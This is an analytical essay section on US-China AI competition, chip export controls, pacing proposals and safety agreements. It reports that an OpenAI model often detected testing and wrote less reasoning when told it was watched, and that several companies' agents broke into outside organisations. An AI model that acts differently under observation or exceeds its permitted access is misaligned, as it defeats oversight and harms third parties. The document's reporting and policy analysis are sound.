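In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number called "decisiveness" sets how much a better score improves a country's chance of winning. A country that is 0.2 ahead after its precautions have slowed it down has a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 98% chance if it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and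 the leader's safety again becomes D/e.

They found that races usually become more dangerous as luck matters less, because cutting corners then does more to improve a competitor's odds of winning. If more computing power reliably produces better models, luck plays a fairly small role in AI development, which strengthens the temptation to skip precautions.

Information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the 2013 paper, a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that learn they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have a reason to take more risks.

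Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, meaning that small advantages decide the outcome of the race. Otherwise public knowledge tends to be safer, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less. This offers some support for restrictions that create a large, visible gap, but much less for restrictions that create a small, visible gap in a highly decisive race.

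A lead also can't make a country more careful if the country doesn't know it has one. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders had exaggerated their progress. The United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. American AI companies are less likely to make such a large mistake because they can test Chinese models as soon as they come out, but they can't see what Chinese laboratories keep private.

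Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader in the original model has a safety level of 0.8 and the second team 0.4. If each side's system accounts for half of the danger, the overall safety level is 0.6. Both sides then cut their precautions further, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Chip restrictions could help in such races even if the leader became no more careful, since a country that can run fewer AI systems accounts for less of the danger.

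The same researchers suggested that democracies probably care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when competing with a careless autocracy than when competing with another democracy. This supports the claim that a careless rival makes the leader less careful, though whether China is such a rival depends on the evidence about its companies and government.

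However, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe concluded in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that one country's lead can increase the total risk. Their model is a race over many rounds, and in each round a country can either use its technology or wait until it understands the risks better. A country that is behind usually waits if it has little chance of winning or doesn't greatly mind losing. But if it is hostile and its technology is fairly good, it uses the technology anyway, because it expects to lose if it waits. If that country caught up with the leader, it could achieve the same performance more safely, and the total risk would fall.

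A lead can make the leading country less careful, because it may take more risks in the hope of winning before the other country causes a disaster.

China's best developers are several months behind and can copy much of what American companies do, so they look more like the capable laggard in this model than the hopeless one. Restrictions that push them back by a few months probably won't persuade them to give up. But restrictions also leave China with weaker technology, which makes gambling less attractive. Stafford and colleagues cautioned against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers. In their model, enmity never lowers the risk and often raises it, so they thought reducing enmity might work better.

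They also found that making a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk if it encourages countries to use powerful versions they would otherwise have held back. An AI company could increase risk in the same way. It might spend six months learning to monitor its agents, then use the new monitor to justify giving the agents control of its servers.

The researchers chose the numbers in all three models to explore how races work, and didn't estimate them from the behaviour of AI companies. The companies' past actions are better evidence of whether leaders use their lead for safety work.

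### Anthropic's six-week delay

In a second essay on pacing, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

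People outside Anthropic can't check the delay, since they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, made this objection but accepted that something had probably been delayed. Anthropic had already disclosed, in the documents for its stock market listing, a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The post also pointed out that Anthropic had kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

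Anthropic had given up more earlier in the year, when it held back Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is the clearest case of a developer giving up part of its lead for safety, though the estimate of the loss is Amodei's own. It also fits the theory, because a company that was already behind would have found a four-month delay much harder to accept.

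Anthropic's November pretraining delay will probably do little to slow AI progress, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland said this estimate was probably slightly too low.

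Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all the leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days. These measures target the use of AI to build better AI, which could otherwise greatly speed up progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

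| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
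| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent, and Lifland described his as highly uncertain. They also depend on companies keeping the waiting periods in place as progress speeds up. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock concluded that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for.

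The benefit of a delay can still outlast the delay itself. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop spies from stealing its next model, the benefit could last for as long as the model is dangerous.

### OpenAI's pause and a summer of incidents

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28, 2026, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

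Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described a pause at an earlier stage of development. When OpenAI found that an Astra model was extremely good at hacking, it stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. About half the time, the model could tell that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

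OpenAI lost time and money by pausing, so the pause is evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down. But a lead is most useful for safety if the developer keeps waiting when the results are unclear, and by Rodriguez's account OpenAI resumed before its testers had the answer they were looking for.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. By December they had given evaluators some access, but less than they had promised, Mowshowitz reported in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The companies want to protect their trade secrets, and competition makes those secrets more valuable.

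Several American companies lost control of AI agents in 2026, though none of the reported incidents did catastrophic damage. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, a Meta model hacked another company during a security test because a configuration error had given it internet access. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

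These incidents happened while American companies were several months ahead of China. That lead did not ensure that they kept their test systems off the open internet, though doing so would have taken very little time. The incidents don't prove that the lead made anyone careless, because companies with the most capable agents have more chances to lose control of them, and Chinese companies may have had incidents that they didn't report.

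### The closest rivals are other American companies

In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, whichever country that team is in. Suppose an American company has a capability of 1, another American company has 0.95 and the best Chinese company has 0.7, with an enmity of 0.5 among all three. The leader's safety is then 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 0.1. If chip restrictions reduce the Chinese company's capability to 0.5, the leader's safety is still 0.1, because the second American company is still at 0.95.

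If a law or an agreement made the two American companies slow down together, the gap with China would become the one that matters. The leader could then maintain a safety level of 0.6 before the restrictions and 1 after them. American companies may mind one another's success less than they mind China's. But they compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and by Amodei's figures they are much closer to one another than to China.

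Rodriguez points out that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause covers any competitor, American or Chinese.

A national lead is therefore much more useful for safety if the leading country's companies are bound by common limits. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's first pacing proposal in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later suggested a limit based partly on "perplexity", a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which is low for strong models. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

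In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought that limiting perplexity would help, but less than other limits, partly because a company could cheat. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text very badly, because that text contains the letter, and so would appear to stay within the limit. Pachocki himself noted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining.

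These difficulties are a reason to have inspectors as well as a formula, but common limits are still just as necessary. Without such limits, a longer lead over China mainly gives American companies more time to compete with each other.

### China as a reason not to regulate

The US government could impose such limits, but officials and companies often cite competition with China as a reason not to. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban passed the House of Representatives but did not become law.

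OpenAI made a similar appeal in March 2025, the same month it endorsed strict export controls. It warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. A campaign for chip restrictions that plays up the Chinese threat may persuade Congress to deny chips to China, but it may also persuade Congress to reject domestic rules that would slow American companies down.

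President Trump's response to Amodei's September proposal suggests that a larger lead would not weaken this argument against rules, although supporters of restrictions can reply that it would. Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues note that he also insisted that the United States was already leading China and would continue to do so. Someone who believes that the winner takes everything can find a reason to extend a lead, however large it is.

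Amodei uses a milder version of the argument. His second essay called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thought the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back, including the three export control bills in Congress. He sees the restrictions and the domestic rules as belonging together, but Congress could pass the restrictions without the rules.

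Abiri argues that the case against regulation depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer overall. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a small difference in scores can still take many months to make up, and the American lead measured in months has not disappeared.

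On the second assumption, Abiri observes that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, and says that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. That may apply to a requirement to report accidents or publish test results, but it is less relevant to a 90-day waiting period, whose purpose is to slow AI development. On the third, he argues that unregulated companies would build capabilities that adversaries and criminals would soon obtain. The risk is real for any model that others can steal or copy, but a country that regulates its own companies still faces the danger from foreign models.

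### How much of the lead would safety rules use up?

A different argument for regulation is that the lead matters, but the United States can keep most of it while regulating AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers two ways to slow down. The government could limit what companies use to improve their models, such as computing power or AI research assistants. Or companies could keep improving their models but test them for longer before release.

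If the United States limited the computing power its companies use to develop AI, it would lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it. By the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into months of lead, American companies that used half as much compute for development would lose a little over three months. Chip restrictions have probably set Chinese developers back by a similar amount, so the time gained could offset one such cut. The same conversion suggests that the restrictions extend the lead by less than their supporters hope, and that American restraint would shorten it by less than its opponents fear.

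Longer testing before release might shrink the American lead even less. If new American models came out six months later, Chinese developers would have to wait to copy them, so their own models would probably be delayed too. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably hold and might widen. But later releases would help more against misuse than against loss of control, because they would not slow progress inside American companies, where an agent might escape control before release.

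The AI Futures Project estimated that if American development stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the present gap because China would have nothing new to copy. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules for all leading American companies. One would require them to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research they would have to publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

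The group gave an example in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes power from humans. Careful regulation reduces this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group offered the numbers only to illustrate how much a year might achieve if companies used it well, and how much danger would remain. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States now has, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

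Slowing down could even increase the American lead in the most dangerous systems. The AI Futures Project says that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state. If they rush to build a superhuman AI, Chinese spies might steal it soon after it is finished, and the lead would disappear. If the companies slowed their research while improving their security, they would build it later but might prevent its theft. Amodei gave better security as one of his two reasons for Anthropic's six-week delay.

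## Do the restrictions help or hurt the chance of a safety agreement?

If making AI safe takes longer than the American lead lasts, the United States will need China's cooperation. In 2026 the two governments talked about AI even as Washington tightened its chip rules, but they announced only modest agreements.

### Leverage and distrust

Some people who work on export controls see them as a way to get China to negotiate. If China had as many chips as the United States, they argue, it would be well placed to race and would have no reason to slow down. If it were falling behind, it might prefer a joint slowdown to losing. They compare this to arms control, in which countries give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before it. They also think Beijing already takes the restrictions for granted, so keeping them does little further damage to relations.

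A chip shortage gives Beijing a reason to negotiate, but the reason is much stronger if a deal would bring it more chips. Washington has less to offer if it intends to keep the restrictions whatever Beijing does.

The opposing view is that the restrictions make an agreement less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the two countries has held back an international framework for safe AI, and that the American approach to China could prevent one. This is hard to test, because nobody knows what the two countries would have agreed to without the restrictions. But the restrictions could plausibly make China more suspicious of American proposals. A Chinese official who receives an American proposal to limit the size of training runs has to guess whether it is meant to prevent a disaster or to preserve the American lead. The official has more reason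 to suspect the second motive if the United States is also withholding chips to preserve that lead.

Both sides could be right, since restrictions can make a deal both more valuable to Beijing and less believable. Suppose Beijing would gain 10 from a deal if Washington kept its word and lose 5 if it didn't. Beijing should accept if it puts the chance of Washington keeping its word above about 33%. If a chip shortage raises the possible gain to 20, that threshold falls to 20%. But if the restrictions also cut Beijing's confidence from 40% to 15%, it will reject a deal that it would have accepted without them.

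### How Beijing answered Amodei

In his September essay, Amodei called for China's cooperation in slowing AI and for a ban on selling powerful chips to China. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for all parties to work together and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, KPBS reported. China's commerce ministry also rejected American accusations about distillation, calling it a common practice.

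Chinese commentators were blunter. Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, complained that Amodei wanted China's help with pacing AI development while openly trying to widen the American lead, according to Stan. The state newspaper Global Times said in an editorial that shutting China out of global AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*.

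These reactions are weak evidence that the restrictions have made Beijing less interested in safety. China wants the chips and would object to the restrictions whatever it thought about AI risk. Guo criticised the essay but did not reject cooperation. The objection is still reasonable. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that, from Beijing's perspective, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute.

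Beijing also fears American AI. The day after Amodei published his essay, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking. A government with that fear has reason to want limits on American models, but also to distrust American inspectors. MacCarthy reported in July that Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance.

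### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Official contact continued after the response to Amodei. About a week later, American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

Xi then visited Washington for a summit with Trump. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could prevent misunderstandings. For example, if a Chinese company lost control of AI agents and they attacked American servers, Beijing could explain that it was an accident before Washington treated it as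 an act of war.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the United States and China to use their planned AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the speech. This is the part of the dialogue closest to AI companies' safety practices, but it doesn't oblige any company to adopt the practices exchanged.

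The chip restrictions soon tested this contact. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so Bessent's department helped produce it while he led the American side of the AI dialogue. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion". China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

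Trump and Xi nevertheless met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

When describing that agreement, Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second, narrower wording might allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards, but the article describes no way for either country to check whether the other is complying.

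The restrictions have not ended official talks on AI safety, even when Washington tightened them three days before a summit. But the talks aren't evidence that the restrictions helped, because both leaders also wanted to preserve a trade truce, and exchanging warnings commits each side to little. An agreement to open data centres to inspectors would require far more trust, and the restrictions may have made such an agreement harder to reach.

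The American lead created a different obstacle. At the end of the September summit, Trump said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Before the summit, he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Restrictions can therefore reduce the United States' reason to offer a deal even when they give China more reason to seek one.

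### Were chips part of the bargain?

The public record of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't connect chips with safety. Trump didn't mention AI chips in his opening remarks, and China left them out of its official account, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on military use, and that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. The public record can't show whether either side has ever proposed exchanging chips for safety measures, because governments often make such offers in private.

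The restrictions seem to give Washington some leverage. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". She thought this gave Beijing a reason to stay on good terms with Trump and to avoid restricting its exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products.

This is leverage over trade, however. If Washington eases chip restrictions to obtain rare earths, it can't offer the same concession in exchange for tests of dangerous AI models. At the September summit the two governments also discussed coal, tariffs and investment, all of which compete with AI safety for a place in any bargain. China has leverage too, because American manufacturers need its minerals.

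### Selling chips on safety terms

Conditional access means selling chips to a rival only if it meets agreed safety or verification terms. Unlike a simple ban, it would give a Chinese developer a direct reason to improve its safety practices, because doing so would get it more chips. The January 2026 policy on the H200 attached conditions to sales, but none required testing the models that buyers would train.

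Two proposals describe how such a system might work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls for an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with IAEA safeguards, which the agency's inspectors check. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests a wider bargain in which countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and keep chips from countries that refused to join.

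| | Belfield | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety terms? | An international AI agency, probably made up of US allies at first | Member states negotiate standards, and each writes them into its own law |
| What does a country receive? | Permission to import large numbers of the best chips | Chips and software, with help such as subsidised use of AI models or cash for poorer members |
| Who checks? | The agency, using reports, audits and possibly inspections | Inspectors from a central body, other members and national intelligence services |
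| What happens after a breach? | The country can't import the best chips until it complies again | Members can expel the country and cut off its supply |

For example, a Chinese company might want 20,000 chips that the current rules forbid. Under conditional access, it would first agree to test whether each large model can help make weapons, can hack or shows signs of escaping control, and to keep the weights private if the model failed. It would also register its data centre and the serial number of every chip. The supplier would then deliver 5,000 chips. Inspectors would visit, and outside testers would examine the company's next model before release. If the company had kept its promises, the supplier would send another 5,000. If it had released a model that failed the tests, deliveries would stop.

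The terms would have to improve safety enough to outweigh the capability the extra chips would add. Requiring only a published test report would probably not be enough.

Conditional access is a bad trade for someone who mainly fears the Chinese state, because the state could override any safeguards a company had promised. O'Keefe acknowledged that the scheme would work best if private companies did most of the AI development, because governments may be lenient with projects that serve their own security.

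Neither proposal was written mainly as an offer to China. Belfield thought an agency without China was more likely, partly because of Chinese objections to the chip controls. The restrictions that make access to chips attractive could therefore discourage China, the most important buyer, from joining. Belfield conceded that China might also see the agreement as hostile, but said it would at least offer a way out of the existing ban. O'Keefe left open whether only democracies could join.

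A more ambitious plan would bind both countries from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and prohibit some dangerous research. Members would track chips and check how developers used them. China might find shared limits easier to accept than a rule under which American officials judge Chinese companies, but the United States would have to slow its own companies too.

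### What inspectors could find out

Locating chips is easier than judging whether a company is careful. Belfield proposed a registry that would track each advanced chip from the factory to the scrapheap. Reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start one. Auditors could then visit randomly chosen data centres and compare the chips there with the registry.

A trusted server can also check a chip's location remotely, by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the answer takes 10 milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't prove the chip is far away, because a busy network can delay it. The tracking that the Chip Security Act would require, and that Nvidia plans for some customers, would help show where the chips are, but not what developers do with them.

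Counting a developer's chips helps auditors work out the most it could have trained. A data centre with 5,000 H100s would need nearly eight months at full speed for a run of 10^26 operations, so an inspector who visited after three months could rule out a finished run of that size there. To learn more, auditors might use anonymised usage reports. Belfield described sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy without seeing what it was calculating.

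But limiting the number of operations used in training only roughly limits how dangerous a model can be. Kimi K3 could attack a small company network even though Chinese training runs had stayed well below 10^26 operations, and better methods will make smaller runs more capable. The agreement would also have to cover Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips already in China, since a registry of new American exports would include neither.

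Some safety terms are much easier to check than others:

| Safety term | How outsiders could check it | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay in a registered data centre | Timed signals and visits | Whether the company uses unregistered chips elsewhere |
| No training run exceeds an agreed size | Chip counts and usage reports | How capable a smaller run's model is |
| Weights of dangerous models stay private | Anyone can see whether the company publishes them | Whether a spy has copied them |
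| Outside experts test models before release | The experts confirm that they had access | Whether the model behaves the same way outside the test |
| The company monitors its own AI agents | Visits and interviews with staff | What happens between visits |

An agreement could therefore begin with promises about publishing weights and giving testers access. Outsiders can check whether these promises are kept without knowing whether a model is safe. The promises would mainly reduce misuse by criminals and terrorists. They would do less to prevent loss of control, which can begin inside a company, where checks are more intrusive and less conclusive.

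Neither country is likely to welcome such checks. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show which program it is running. Americans have resisted inspections too. In the 1990s, the US drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips for tampering with the remote monitoring.

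Many of these methods were still unproven when O'Keefe wrote. He warned that nobody knew how reliable hardware checks could become against a well-funded opponent, or whether countries could check one another at an acceptable cost. The IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on a standard form for its inspections, a discouraging precedent if dangerous AI is only a year or two away.

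### Will China still want American chips?

The offer of chips loses value as China's own chips improve. O'Keefe thought a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his scheme unless China joined it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers can increasingly make up for weaker hardware with better methods, so chips won't remain a chokepoint forever.

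Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, which suggests that Washington has some time. But Beijing has already turned away many H200s, and Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for them. Washington would probably have to offer something China wants more, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or more access to rented ones.

The value of the chips to China also limits what Washington can ask for in return. If the restrictions have set the best Chinese models back by about three months, as the Institute for Progress's figures suggest, a Chinese developer would have little reason to accept safety terms that delayed every model by four months. It might accept a month of outside testing, especially if it also needed the chips to serve customers. To get a larger concession from China, Washington would have to offer something besides chips, such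 as matching limits on American companies.

These are reasons to negotiate soon. If a government waits for its leverage to grow, the rival may build its own chips in the meantime, or AI may become dangerous.

### Would either side believe the other?

Beijing has reason to doubt a promise to lift restrictions. Washington has loosened and tightened its chip rules several times since January 2025, and Chatham House called its policy "inconsistent and mercurial". After the November rule, China's commerce ministry complained that the United States had departed from an "important consensus" between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In its statement, the ministry didn't specify which promise Washington had broken, but the complaint suggests Beijing would want a stronger guarantee than a president's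 promise.

Congress could make such a promise harder to give. If the AI OVERWATCH Act became law, Trump could not offer Blackwell-level chips in exchange for safety measures while the act's ban on selling them lasted. A law could also make the promise more credible by specifying which safety terms would reopen sales, but the bills now before Congress don't do this.

A staged exchange would require less trust from both sides. China could let outside testers examine one model, the United States could release one batch of chips, and each could stop if the other failed to deliver. The first steps would have to be small enough that neither country would lose much if the other cheated.

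### Chips that can't be recalled

O'Keefe worried that a country might join, receive computing power and then break the agreement while keeping the hardware. Belfield was less concerned, because chips go out of date so quickly that a developer must keep buying new ones to stay competitive. The threat of losing future deliveries would then help to deter a breach.

Belfield's argument works better for a company trying to build the world's best model than for one that only wants to run a dangerous model it already has. Chips remain useful for years, and even Nvidia's H100 from 2022 is faster than Huawei's newest chip. A buyer that broke the agreement could therefore keep using its American chips to run hacking agents long after deliveries stopped.

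Renting would reduce the problem, since a data centre's owner can cut off a customer. The Commerce Department could also make safety tests a condition of the licences that its November 2026 rule requires. Another idea is a chip that slows or stops unless its supplier regularly sends it digital permission. Such a chip might reassure Washington, but Beijing would have to accept that a foreign government could switch off Chinese companies' computers. MacCarthy observed that the US government had already shown it could use export controls to make American AI models unavailable overnight, which gives other countries reason to be wary.

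### Negotiating before restricting

A country could also offer terms first and impose restrictions only if its rival refused. Chip sales would continue during the talks, but the rival would know that they would end on a fixed date without an agreement. This would make it harder to dismiss the safety terms as a pretext. A refusal would also help persuade allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to join the restrictions.

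The drawback is that the rival could stockpile chips during the talks. The chips that the United States had approved for China by May 2026 would, if they had all arrived, have supplied about as much computing power as all the chips Huawei was expected to make that year. A firm deadline and a monthly limit on sales would reduce this risk, but would also make the policy look more like a restriction from the start.

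The United States has already restricted China's access to AI chips, so it is too late to negotiate first. The closest it could come would be to hold back new restrictions while the two countries negotiated safety terms, and add them if the talks failed. In November it did the opposite, announcing a major restriction just before the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with the latest chip bills still before Congress.

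Washington could also seek a safety agreement without offering chips in return. MacCarthy proposed that a neutral body set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and that approved auditors test all American and Chinese models against them. American cloud companies and websites that host AI models would have to refuse any foreign open-weight model that failed. Because Chinese developers want American users, they would have a reason to pass the tests even if they no longer needed American chips. MacCarthy suggested starting by exchanging information about risks and testing methods, without expecting an early agreement. Bessent described roughly the same approach in November.
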